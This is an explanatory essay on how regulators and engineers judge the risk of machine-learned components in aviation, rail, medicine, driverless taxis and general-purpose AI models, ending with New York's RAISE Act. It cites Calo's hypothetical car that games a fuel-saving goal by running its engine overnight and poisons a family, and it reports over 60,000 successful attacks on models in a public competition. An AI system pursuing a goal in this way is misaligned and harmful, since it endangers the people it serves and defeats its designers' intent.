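The figure of one in a billion per flight hour came from a rough division of past accident risk. Accident records suggested about one serious accident per million flight hours, with aircraft systems causing about a tenth of them. That gave a target of one in 10 million for all systems together. According to the training company Sassofia (2024), regulators then "arbitrarily" assumed that an aircraft has about 100 possible catastrophic failures and gave each an equal share of the target, or one in a billion.

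No company can test for 3 billion hours, because even a thousand aircraft each flying 3,000 hours a year would need a thousand years. Engineers instead calculate the probability of a dangerous failure from the known failure rates of individual parts. If two independent pumps each fail once in 100,000 hours, and an aircraft is in danger only if both fail in the same hour, the probability of that happening in any given hour is about 1 in 10 billion.

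The FAA also requires that no single failure can cause a catastrophe. It treats the numbers as guidelines, so meeting them is some evidence of safety but not necessarily enough. This is sensible, because a calculated probability of one in a billion can be badly wrong if one assumption is false, such as that the two pumps fail independently.

### Rigour instead of a probability

These calculations work for parts that wear out or break at random. A programming mistake, however, is present from the first flight and causes the same error whenever the same conditions occur. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) explains that aviation's software guidelines deliberately avoid giving software a failure probability. The guidelines instead require a more rigorous development process for software whose failure would do more harm.

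EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, said in a reply to Airbus that, for development errors, it translates an objective such as "extremely improbable" into a level of confidence in the development process, such as level A. Nobody can show that level A software fails less than once in a billion hours. Regulators accept the process because it gives engineers many chances to find mistakes and because aircraft developed this way have a good record.

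A neural network doesn't fit this process well. *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation by SAE International and EUROCAE, the two bodies writing aviation's machine learning standard, reports that nobody can trace a learned model's detailed design back to its requirements, which is the same gap as in cars.

Test coverage, one of the usual checks, is misleadingly easy to pass with a neural network. Engineers measure how much of a program's code their tests run, because code that no test reaches may contain an unintended function. Thomas and Conrad (2025), in *Safety Argumentation for ML-Enabled Perception Systems for Autonomous Trains*, point out that a network's code has a very simple structure, so one random input can run much of it. A single photograph of an empty runway might produce an excellent coverage score but show almost nothing about how the network responds to an aircraft on the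 runway.

### Probability returns

Pai expects regulators to require both rigour and a probability target for learned components. A fixed network always gives the same answer to the same input, so its errors are not random in the way a pump's failures are. But inputs vary from flight to flight, and engineers can estimate how often the aircraft will meet one that the network gets wrong.

Pai's example is a camera system that warns pilots when a taxiing aircraft approaches a "No Entry" sign. Pilots are supposed to see the sign themselves, so losing the warning is a minor failure, limited to one per 1,000 flight hours. A fault tree from earlier work allocates 4 failures per 10,000 flights to missed signs. An aircraft meets about two signs per flight, so Pai halves this rate and sets the learned component a target of missing no more than 1 in 5,000 signs.

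The detector examines 12 images of each sign, and the software confirms the sign if the detector finds it in enough of them. If three detections were enough and errors were independent, the detector could miss the sign in nearly 30% of images and still meet the target. But the errors are not independent, just as they are not across video frames of the same pedestrian, so the detector would have to miss fewer.

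### A network with a complete specification

Some neural networks are easier to check, such as those developed for aircraft collision avoidance. A planned system called ACAS X will use a table that lists the best advice, such as "turn left", for each combination of two aircraft's positions and movements. Even a heavily reduced version of one such table takes more than 2 gigabytes, while a recent flight computer has 512 megabytes of memory, so researchers have trained small networks to reproduce the table.

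In *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026), Christensen, Stefani and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center tested this on two simplified, open-source versions. They compared the network's answer with the table's at every point on the grid. The best network designs got at least 97% right. The researchers stored the correct answers for the remaining points in a small backup table that overrides the network, so the combined system always agrees with the original at the grid points. It is almost a thousand times smaller than the original for horizontal manoeuvres and more than ten times smaller for vertical ones.

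The guarantee covers only the grid points, but real aircraft also fly between them. The full system's tables are also up to 10,000 times larger than those in the experiment. Even so, a 3% error rate did not matter here because the engineers could find and correct every error on the grid. The taxi operator cannot do this for its pedestrian detector because nobody has a table listing the right answer for every possible street scene.

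### EASA's rules and the unfinished standard

EASA's March 2024 guidance introduces "learning assurance", a version of development assurance that focuses on the data, the training process and the model's performance on inputs not used in training. EASA accepts that companies may be unable to explain a model fully and asks them to limit the remaining risk.

EASA also limits where companies may use learned components. Until it has more experience, it will accept only applications whose learned parts are at level C or below. For models trained on unlabelled data, the limit is level D. Engineers can sometimes assign a lower level to each of two independent parts because one backs up the other, but EASA does not allow this inside a learned component.

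The taxi's pedestrian detector would probably not qualify. Failing to detect a pedestrian can cause a serious or fatal injury, which aviation rules would class as hazardous and assign to level B. The operator's limit of one serious collision per 20 million miles is also lenient by aviation standards. At an average of 15 miles an hour, it allows one per 1.3 million hours, while aviation rules would allow one per 10 million hours for each kind of failure.

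EASA began turning its guidance into rules on 10 November 2025 with a proposal, NPA 2025-07. The proposal covers AI that assists people or works in a team with them, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*. EASA told the trade publisher Halldale, in *Navigating the Runway*, that the proposal initially limits how critical an AI system may be and bars safety-related systems from learning while in operation. Companies may retrain a model on the ground and introduce the new version through a documented change process. EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to connect these general requirements to existing aviation rules.

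The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, wants stricter rules. It told Halldale that systems whose decision-making people cannot understand or track are unsuitable for safety-critical uses, and that humans must remain the only decision-makers. In a further draft of its guidance, released for comment in June, however, EASA (2026) also considers advanced automation with no human present during the operation.

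The detailed engineering standard, ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe, is late. Thomas and Conrad report that the committee writing it had planned to publish it by the end of 2024. By August 2025 the target was June 2026, and the committee was working through about 1,800 ballot comments. The European working group's page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, still listed the standard as a draft in late October 2026, with a target of 31 December. *Open-source Stand-Alone Versatile Tensor Accelerator* (2025), a paper on AI hardware, expects regulators to recognise the standard as a way to comply with their rules.

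The first edition of the SAE International and EUROCAE standard will cover only models that are trained on labelled data and do not change in use, up to level C. The two organisations say that a model in service is either "correct and qualified" or incorrect and not qualified, as with ordinary software. But they accept some errors, provided that performance stays above a threshold. A model can therefore count as correct and still make errors, so the safety of the aircraft depends on setting the right threshold.

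### Rail: three routes to acceptance

A 2013 EU regulation lets a railway company accept a risk in one of three ways. The company can follow a recognised code of practice, show that its system is as safe as a similar one already in use, or estimate the risk explicitly and compare it with a criterion. Thomas and Conrad examined all three for a learned system that detects people and obstacles in front of a driverless train.

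The company cannot take the first route yet because no generally accepted code exists for safety-critical machine learning, on the railways or elsewhere. It could still use some existing railway rules as part of an explicit estimate.

The second route, which resembles the GAMAB principle, requires a suitable comparison. Driverless metros are a poor match because their tracks are protected. The company could instead compare its system with a human train driver, but researchers disagree about how well drivers perform. A common simple assumption is that drivers make one error per 1,000 hours, which would set a demanding standard for the detector. Thomas and Conrad cite a study of real accidents that found drivers could avoid only 30% of collisions with obstacles, even in good visibility.

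Matching a careful human driver is a much weaker requirement for a train than for a taxi. A car in a city can stop quickly, so an attentive driver prevents most collisions. A fast train may need a kilometre to stop, so a driver who sees someone on the track can often do little more than sound the horn. Thomas and Conrad suggest that realistic data on drivers could substantially lower the safety targets and make learned systems more feasible. Lower targets would be reasonable if no system could do better than a driver, but a detector with long-range sensors might see an obstacle much earlier. A company could then match the human record while failing to prevent many avoidable collisions.

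The remaining option is explicit estimation. The German research project safe.trAIn considers a 1% chance of failure on demand appropriate, meaning the system may miss one in 100 of the obstacles it needs to detect. Showing this with 95% confidence takes about 300 independent encounters without a failure, compared with 120,000 for the taxi's detector. The railway could stage 300 encounters on a test track, but it would still have to show that they resemble real ones.

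Whether a 1% miss rate is low enough depends on how often people and obstacles appear. A 2015 amendment to the EU regulation gives design targets for technical failures, including at most one failure per 10 million operating hours when a failure could directly kill a small number of people. If a train encounters a person it needs to detect once every 100,000 operating hours, a detector that misses 1% of them exactly meets that target. If people appear ten times as often, the same detector fails ten times as often as the target allows. Thomas and Conrad say researchers have not yet settled how to account for obstacle frequency.

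They also doubt that a learned component alone could meet the target in most safety-critical uses. They recommend combining it with conventional software, different sensors and checks against maps, so that the target applies to the whole system.

### Who decides, and when

The National Academies describe setting a tolerable risk as a dialogue among engineers, companies, regulators and the public. The medical, aviation and rail industries set this level at different times, and different people make the final decision in each.

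| | Who decides what is acceptable | When |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | The manufacturer proposes, and a regulator or certifier judges the benefits and risks | For each device, before sale |
| Aviation | The regulator sets limits for all aircraft and checks each design against them | Mostly decades before the design exists |
| Rail | The company chooses a route and applies it, and an independent body assesses the work | At each significant change |

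Aviation rules fix the risk limit in advance, which protects it from commercial pressure. A manufacturer that has spent billions on an aircraft cannot argue that the benefits to passengers justify a risk of one in 100 million. But it may be impossible to verify that a new technology meets such a limit, so EASA has kept learned components out of the most critical functions.

Medical regulators can accept a component that is often wrong if patients are better off with it, so machine learning has spread much faster in medicine than in aviation or rail. But each decision depends on an estimate of benefit, which may not hold when doctors use the device on other patients. Rail rules allow more than one way to show that a risk is acceptable, which helps only if one of them is usable. For a learned obstacle detector, the company may have to justify the safety criterion as well as show that the detector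 meets it.

Each industry would handle the taxi operator's monthly update differently. A medical regulator could approve the tests in January and let the operator release every version that passes them. Under EASA's proposal, each new version would go through a documented change process, if the regulator accepted the detector at all. A railway company would first decide for itself whether replacing the detector was a significant change, and would need the full risk assessment only if it was.

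## Whether learned behaviour can be judged reasonable

Medical, aviation and rail regulators all assume that somebody can examine the evidence about a component and decide whether its remaining risk is reasonable. A sceptic could deny that anyone can do this for a component whose behaviour comes from data. The argument has four steps:

1. To call a risk reasonable is to judge precautions against foreseeable hazards.
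2. Engineers foresee hazards, and decide how much precaution each one deserves, by reasoning from a specification.
3. A learned component has no adequate specification.
4. Nobody can therefore judge its residual risk to be reasonable. People can only observe the risk.

On this view, the taxi operator can count the pedestrians its taxis hit over 60 million miles, but it cannot know whether it took the right precautions because it does not know what the detector will get wrong next. If the sceptic is right, a positive risk balance still makes sense because it only compares crash rates, but "unreasonable risk" and ALARP have no clear meaning for the detector.

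### Three gaps

*Mind the Gaps* (Burton, Habli and colleagues, 2020) draws on engineering, ethics and law to describe the underlying problem in terms of three gaps that autonomous systems can open.

| Gap | What is missing | Example from the taxis |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic | A complete specification of what people want the system to do | Nobody can write out everything that "drive safely across town" requires |
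| Responsibility | A person with enough control and knowledge to bear moral blame | The passenger was reading, and no engineer chose to miss the road worker |
| Liability | The usual conditions for compensating a victim | The injured woman cannot prove that anyone was careless |

The semantic gap would exist even if programmers wrote all of the taxi's software by hand. McDermid and colleagues, some of whom also worked on *Mind the Gaps*, point out that people are good at pursuing goals that others have only partly defined. Someone who agrees to drive from York to London fills in the details on the way. A machine driver has to settle those details too, such as how much room to leave a wobbling cyclist. Part of the sceptic's complaint therefore applies to any software that drives on open streets, although machine learning widens the gap.

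Lawmakers can close the liability gap without closing the semantic gap. Britain, for example, makes insurers pay people injured by self-driving vehicles, but this does not settle whether the risk was reasonable.

### Things people judge without a specification

People often judge the risk of something without knowing how it works inside. Doctors prescribed paracetamol for decades without a full account of how it relieves pain. Builders use timber, which nobody designed, and examiners license drivers without knowing how their brains work.

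A drug company might give a new medicine to 3,000 people. The trial has a 95% chance of including at least one case of a side effect that affects one patient in 1,000, but about a 14% chance if the side effect affects one in 20,000. Regulators know this when they approve the drug. They judge whether the trial was large enough, whether the benefit justifies the risk, and whether doctors' reports will reveal the rarer effects later.

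Timber can be judged in a similar way. If an engineer breaks 59 beams chosen at random from a supply, there is a 95% chance that at least one of them is among the weakest 5%. The engineer can then design the building so that no beam carries more than a fraction of the load that broke the weakest beam tested.

Engineers and regulators can therefore decide on precautions without a specification, and the second step of the argument is false as it stands. But for drugs, timber and drivers, there is some reason to expect untested cases to resemble tested ones. Next year's tablets will contain the same molecule, engineers understand why a knot weakens a beam, and a new driver has eyes and a brain much like everyone else's. There is no comparable reason for the taxi's detector, which the operator replaces every month.

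Troubitsyna, Alvarez and colleagues report a similar concern in *Methods and Tools for the Engineering and Assurance of Safe Autonomous Systems*, which covers a 2024 seminar at Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science. The participants came from carmakers, aviation, universities and government agencies, and the report does not attribute views to individuals. Hardware follows physical laws and written software follows logical ones, so engineers have well-tested theories of how each can fail, which they use to decide what to test. They have no comparable theory for learned models. Participants in one session concluded that this limits learned models to functions whose failure people are willing to accept, and that engineers should use these low-risk applications to gain experience.

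A better sceptical argument is that a learned component has neither a specification nor a theory that could replace one.

The timber example also suggests a partial remedy, because a builder who is unsure about a beam puts less weight on it. The operator can't reduce the load on a detector, but it can make the taxi drive more cautiously. The National Academies give the example of a vision system that cannot identify an object 100 metres ahead. The vehicle should slow down as it approaches, to give the system more time and a better view. This only works if the component's reported confidence is accurate. When it predicts where a pedestrian may go next with 99% confidence, it should be right 99% of the time.

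### How much of the specification is missing

Conventional engineering often works without complete specifications. According to Troubitsyna and colleagues, engineers who use mathematical proofs to verify software usually model only the core safety functions, and their proofs depend on the context. The seminar participants thought it unlikely that anyone could model a neural network this way. But engineers have had some success modelling vehicles' path-planning software, and they can also specify monitors that restrict what a learned component may do.

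Methods such as AMLAS already require engineers to specify the training data for the learned part. The National Academies add that several teams could write these requirements independently and compare them. The comparison can reveal an omission before anyone is hurt, for example when one team lists clothing and another does not, but it will not reveal something every team forgets, such as reflective strips.

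Designers can also plot a learning curve, which shows how a component's accuracy improves with more data. They can use it to weigh the cost of data against the cost of precautions elsewhere, which the sceptic says they cannot do. Suppose the taxi's detector fails in 1 of 1,000 critical encounters, and each tenfold increase in training images halves that rate. Reaching the limit of 1 in 40,000 would take more than 200,000 times as many images. The designers should clearly reduce the risk another way, such as by adding a sensor or lowering speeds. However, the curve describes average performance and may be a poor guide to performance on a rare group.

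Restricting the operational design domain removes some situations engineers would otherwise have to specify. A taxi that never drives in fog does not need to recognise people in fog, but something has to detect the fog. The National Academies warn that a learned component used for this will also make mistakes, so the taxi may keep driving in conditions its designers excluded.

Independent safeguards can help more, because engineers can specify them in the ordinary way. The designers of a simple radar brake, for example, do not have to define a pedestrian. Troubitsyna and colleagues report that specialists in every industry at the seminar, especially aviation, saw conventional safeguards as a way to gain confidence in a learned component. They also noted that using a safeguard sacrifices much of the flexibility that made learning attractive. Someone also has to decide which system takes priority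 when the outputs of the radar and the learned software conflict.

These methods leave a smaller gap than the sceptic describes. Engineers can specify the task, data, domain and safeguards, but not how the model gets from an image to an answer, so they cannot work out in advance which people it will miss.

### Judging the developer's choices

Even if nobody can judge the model directly, people can judge what the operator did in developing and deploying it. The operator chose which images to collect, how to test the detector, where to send the taxis and what to monitor afterwards. Each choice has a cost and an expected benefit, and an identifiable person approved it. This also narrows the responsibility gap, because a manager may have chosen to release the detector without testing it around roadworks, even though no engineer chose for it to miss the road worker.

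In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) defend this approach for general-purpose AI models by comparing it with aerospace. Engineers test an engine by throwing birds into it, but to consider it safe they also rely on the decisions they made throughout its design to reduce the chance of harm. Feakins and colleagues criticise safety arguments in which a finished AI model is declared safe to release because tests found nothing wrong.

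Others can also judge how a developer responds to uncertainty. Suppose two detectors are each expected to cause 2.5 serious pedestrian collisions a year across the fleet. The plausible range is 2 to 3 for the first and 0.5 to 10 for the second, which includes rates twice as high as that of human drivers. The Dagstuhl participants thought that companies should consider this range as well as the expected figure, and collect more data before release if the range is too wide. An operator that released the second detector without further testing would have made a worse decision, even if it later turned out to be excellent.

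A careful developer can still make an unacceptable product, though, and may have to recall its taxis even if it was not negligent. Judging the developer's conduct is therefore more useful in negligence law than in vehicle safety law.

It is also easier to show that one choice was unreasonable than that all the remaining risk is reasonable. If the operator knew about the reflective strips and could have fixed the problem cheaply, one collision may be enough to show that its decision was unreasonable, but no single piece of evidence can show that it has dealt with every failure it should have found.

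### Foreseeing a failure and foreseeing its kind

The sceptic can reply that everyone knows a pedestrian detector will sometimes fail, but knowing this is different from knowing how it will fail. The operator could not have added pictures of reflective strips before it suspected that they were a problem.

The House of Lords faced this question in *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963). Workers in Edinburgh had left a manhole open under a tent, with paraffin lamps around it. An eight-year-old boy went in with a lamp, which fell into the hole and caused an explosion that burned him badly. The court allowed his claim even though the explosion was unforeseeable, because burns from a lamp were foreseeable and it did not matter that they came about in an unexpected way.

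A year later, the Court of Appeal took a narrower view in *Doughty v Turner Manufacturing* (1964). A factory worker knocked a lid into a vat of extremely hot liquid. A minute or two later, a chemical reaction that nobody had known about made the liquid erupt and burn a man standing nearby. The injured man lost because the court held that a splash was foreseeable but an eruption was not.

The outcome for the taxi operator could depend on how broadly a court describes the failure. It is plainly foreseeable that a detector will miss a pedestrian, but it was much less foreseeable that reflective strips would make a person invisible to the detector before anyone had tested them. The broad description seems better here because hitting an undetected pedestrian is the harm the detector is meant to prevent.

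Some learned behaviour would be surprising even when described broadly. In *Is the Law Ready for Driverless Cars?* (2018), the legal scholar Ryan Calo imagines a hybrid car that experiments with ways to save fuel. The car learns that it uses the least fuel when it starts the day with a full battery, so it runs its engine overnight in the garage, and the fumes kill the family. Even a designer who had thought carefully about collisions might never have considered that the car could poison people.

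Andrew Selbst raises a related problem in *Negligence and AI's Human Users* (2020). A doctor who relies on an AI tool may have no way to predict which of its answers are wrong. If the doctor behaved as carefully as anyone could, negligence law may leave the injured patient without compensation.

The more a component can do, the more serious the problem is. A pedestrian detector only draws boxes around people. It can miss someone, report someone who is not there, or put the box in the wrong place. Engineers can foresee all of these errors and work out how each would affect the taxi, even if they cannot predict, for example, which pedestrian's coat will cause one. Calo's car could control its own engine at any hour, so it could behave in many more ways that its designers would not expect.

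Some precautions also work when the cause is unknown. The detector recognised the road worker only when the taxi was 12 metres away, which was too late to stop at 30 miles an hour. At 20 miles an hour, the taxi could have stopped in 10 to 11 metres. The operator could have slowed its taxis near roadworks without knowing about reflective strips, as long as it knew that detectors are less reliable in unusual scenes.

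It is hard to decide how much to spend on precautions against unknown failures, because their benefit is even harder to estimate than that of the second sensor, which was already uncertain by a factor of 12. Software that detects unfamiliar objects could help, but the National Academies describe a paradox in building it. Once developers have examples of unfamiliar objects, they will usually want to train the main model on them, which makes the objects familiar.

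### Little good practice to compare with

Courts and regulators usually judge conduct partly by what careful companies already do, but for learned components they have little such practice to compare against. Troubitsyna and colleagues report that engineers still argue for the safety of these components from test results alone, because they have no established way to argue from the quality of the development process. Some participants expected this to continue for the foreseeable future. Others complained that some standards for autonomous vehicles are poor, and that the engineers and corporate representatives on the standards committees have conflicting interests.

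Groups such as the one behind AMLAS offer better guidance, but McDermid and colleagues, who helped to develop AMLAS, concede that it is not precise about how much evidence a safety case needs. The taxi operator can learn from it that training data should be complete and balanced, but not whether 500 pictures of wheelchair users are enough or 50,000 are needed.

This makes judgements less predictable, but courts can still make them. In *The T.J. Hooper*, Hand decided that tugs needed radios before the towing industry had agreed that they did. A court could likewise ask what additional pictures would have cost and what they would probably have achieved.

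The main sources disagree about how much current methods can achieve. McDermid and colleagues would keep established principles, such as looking for single points of failure, and add new methods. The National Academies are stricter, finding that current learned components fall short of safety-critical standards and that developers must redesign them to keep a verified level of accuracy throughout the operational design domain. The Dagstuhl session on theories of failure would keep learned models out of critical functions for now.

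The difference is large for the taxi operator. A pedestrian detector is not a low-risk application, so under the Dagstuhl session's advice the operator could not use one unless other systems could prevent most of the harm from its mistakes. McDermid and colleagues would consider a safety case for the whole vehicle. These opinions are not entirely independent, since two of McDermid's co-authors and Burton attended the seminar, but all of them treat safety as a property of the whole system. That is a good reason to reject the sceptic's conclusion for the taxis, where engineers can supplement the detector with speed limits, other sensors and restrictions on where it operates.

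### A model with no single intended function

The sceptic's argument is strongest for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, because they have no single purpose and people keep finding new uses for them. The same model can write software, discuss an illness or plan a holiday, whereas the taxi's detector has a purpose that its developers can state in a sentence.

A hospital that uses such a model to draft discharge letters can still describe the task, test the model on old letters and have a doctor check each draft. The developer is in a harder position because it releases the same model to hospitals, schools, programmers and criminals.

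*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) examines the usual stages of risk management for the most advanced general-purpose models. Problems arise at the first stage, when a company has to describe the model's intended use and consider foreseeable misuse. Most organisations do not list misuse scenarios systematically. Other companies then modify the model and build it into their own products, so it is unclear where one company's responsibility ends and another's begins.

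The next problem is deciding how much risk is acceptable. Aviation regulators limit the probability of a catastrophe. AI developers instead mostly use capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that trigger extra safeguards. For example, a company might add safeguards once its model can give expert help with making a biological weapon.

A model's capability is only a rough guide to its risk. To use invented figures, suppose ten groups a year try to make a particular weapon, and a model raises each group's chance of success from 0.1% to 0.3%. The model then adds one successful attempt every 50 years on average. If 100 groups a year are trying, the same model adds one every five years. A test of the model's abilities gives the same result in both cases.

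In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) considered limits on risk itself more principled than capability thresholds, but thought estimates of AI risk were too unreliable for companies to base decisions on them directly. They recommended that companies define an acceptable level of risk, use it to help set capability thresholds, and base decisions mainly on those thresholds. They also argued that regulators have more legitimacy than companies to decide what level is acceptable. Two years later, Ziosi and colleagues found that capability thresholds were still the most common approach, and that companies often left out the safety margins that regulators' guidance requires.

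Some developers instead consider how much risk a new model adds to what already exists, as under the GAMAB principle for trains. The answer depends on the baseline, and companies have used human performance, their own previous model and their competitors' models. Ziosi and colleagues warn that a moving baseline can hide a rise in total risk. If a company accepts a 10% increase in risk with each release, the tenth release will be about 2.6 times as risky as the original model.

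Companies also need to judge a model's risks together. A taxi operator can add up serious collisions from different causes, but a model developer has no obvious way to add up cyberattacks, discrimination and help with weapons. Ziosi and colleagues find that developers' published policies mostly assess one risk at a time. It is unclear whether a single unacceptable risk should stop a release when the model is otherwise safe and useful.

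### ALARP for general-purpose models

Feakins and colleagues argue that developers can still apply the ordinary steps of risk reduction. Their example is a model that could help someone make a chemical or biological weapon. The training text is too large for developers to remove every dangerous fact, but they can train the model to refuse harmful requests, add further safeguards because that training is imperfect, and record the remaining risk. A named person then decides whether to accept that risk or spend more on reducing it.

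This approach allows outsiders to judge the developer's choices without a specification of the model. It also requires safeguards that keep working, and a model's safeguards, unlike a car's seat belt, can become less effective when people study them. Ziosi and colleagues cite a public competition in which people found more than 60,000 successful attacks on models from seven companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Amazon. Developers can also train a model to suppress dangerous knowledge, but users with enough access can often restore it.

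ALARP is hard to apply when the possible harm is extreme. Feakins and colleagues note that if a model has even a tiny chance of causing an existential catastrophe, multiplying that chance by the severity seems to give an infinite risk. They suggest that ALARP eases this difficulty because a developer may stop adding precautions when their cost would be grossly disproportionate to the improvement. But if the harm really counts as infinite, no finite cost can be disproportionate to reducing it, and the developer could never release anything.

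Even when the harm is finite, a cost-benefit calculation gives almost no guidance if the reduction in risk is too uncertain. Suppose a safeguard would reduce the yearly chance of a £1 billion disaster, but experts can say only that the reduction is between 1 in a million and 1 in 1,000. The benefit is then between £1,000 and £1 million a year. With a disproportion factor of 10, the developer might have to spend up to £10,000 a year on the safeguard, or up to £10 million.

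British regulators would normally turn to good practice at this point, but Feakins and colleagues acknowledge that AI developers lack the established standards from which other industries derive their safety requirements. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) counted at least 12 companies that had published or announced safety policies for their most advanced models, more than half of them in 2025. The policies vary in scope and detail, and many of their measures are voluntary. Some policies are also vague about their goal, such as the one quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), in which Microsoft promises to keep risks "at an appropriate level".

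A safety case might bring these decisions together, but Ziosi and colleagues question whether it suits a technology that changes so quickly. Engineers developed safety cases for mature systems, and a safety case cannot rule out risks that nobody has identified. Feakins and colleagues are more hopeful, provided that developers start the safety case when development begins and keep it up to date. Their worked example is a basic illustration rather than a completed case, so it does not yet show that the method can support a real release decision.

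### New York's RAISE Act

New York nearly applied "unreasonable risk" directly to such models. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (RAISE Act, 2025) would have prohibited a large developer from releasing a model if the release "would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm". It also required "appropriate safeguards" against that risk. Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The harm had to involve a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or a model that committed the equivalent of a serious crime with no meaningful human intervention.

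After the Senate passed the bill in June 2025, its sponsor, Gounardes (2025), compared AI without basic safeguards to a car without seat belts or airbags. The comparison supports having safeguards, but this law would have been harder to apply than a seat belt standard. Engineers can specify the force that a seat belt must withstand, but the bill did not define an unreasonable risk or provide a way for developers to measure one.

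It did address foreseeability. If someone else used a model to cause harm, the developer would be responsible only if its actions were a substantial factor, the misuse was a reasonably foreseeable and probable consequence, and a different design or better security could reasonably have prevented or reduced the harm. A court could have applied this test to the developer's choices without knowing how the model worked.

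The bill became law in December 2025, but the governor had already agreed with its supporters to change it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that the governor, in a memo, criticised the original as not specific enough. The governor signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, and they take effect on 1 January 2027. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) contains the replacement text.

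| | Act as passed in 2025 | Act as amended in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Type of risk | "Unreasonable", with no definition | "Foreseeable and material" |
| Scale of harm | At least 100 people killed or seriously injured, or $1 billion in damage | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage, in one incident |
| Main duty | Do not release a model that creates such a risk | Publish a safety policy and follow it |
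| Who sets the limit | A court, in the end | The developer, which chooses its own thresholds |

Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) confirms that the amended law no longer contains the ban on release. In Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*, the lawyer Michael Atleson calls the original duty to install safeguards "fundamentally different" from a duty to describe risks. Under the amended law, a developer that sets a lenient threshold, publishes it and keeps to it has met this main duty. In its statement of intent, the legislature still says that safety depends partly on developers taking "due care" in proportion to foreseeable risks, but the law does not list this among the duties.

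The amended definition limits the moving baseline that worries Ziosi and colleagues better than many company policies do. It excludes the risk from information that is already public in a similar form, but only if the source is not a general-purpose model. A developer therefore cannot excuse dangerous output by pointing out that a competitor's model provides it too.

The governor's complaint about specificity is understandable, although the US Safety Act does not define "unreasonable risk" either. Courts gave the phrase a meaning over many years, in cases where they could count broken parts. A court applying the original RAISE Act might have had to rule on a model that had not yet contributed to any disaster, with no failures to count and no agreed way to estimate how likely a disaster was.
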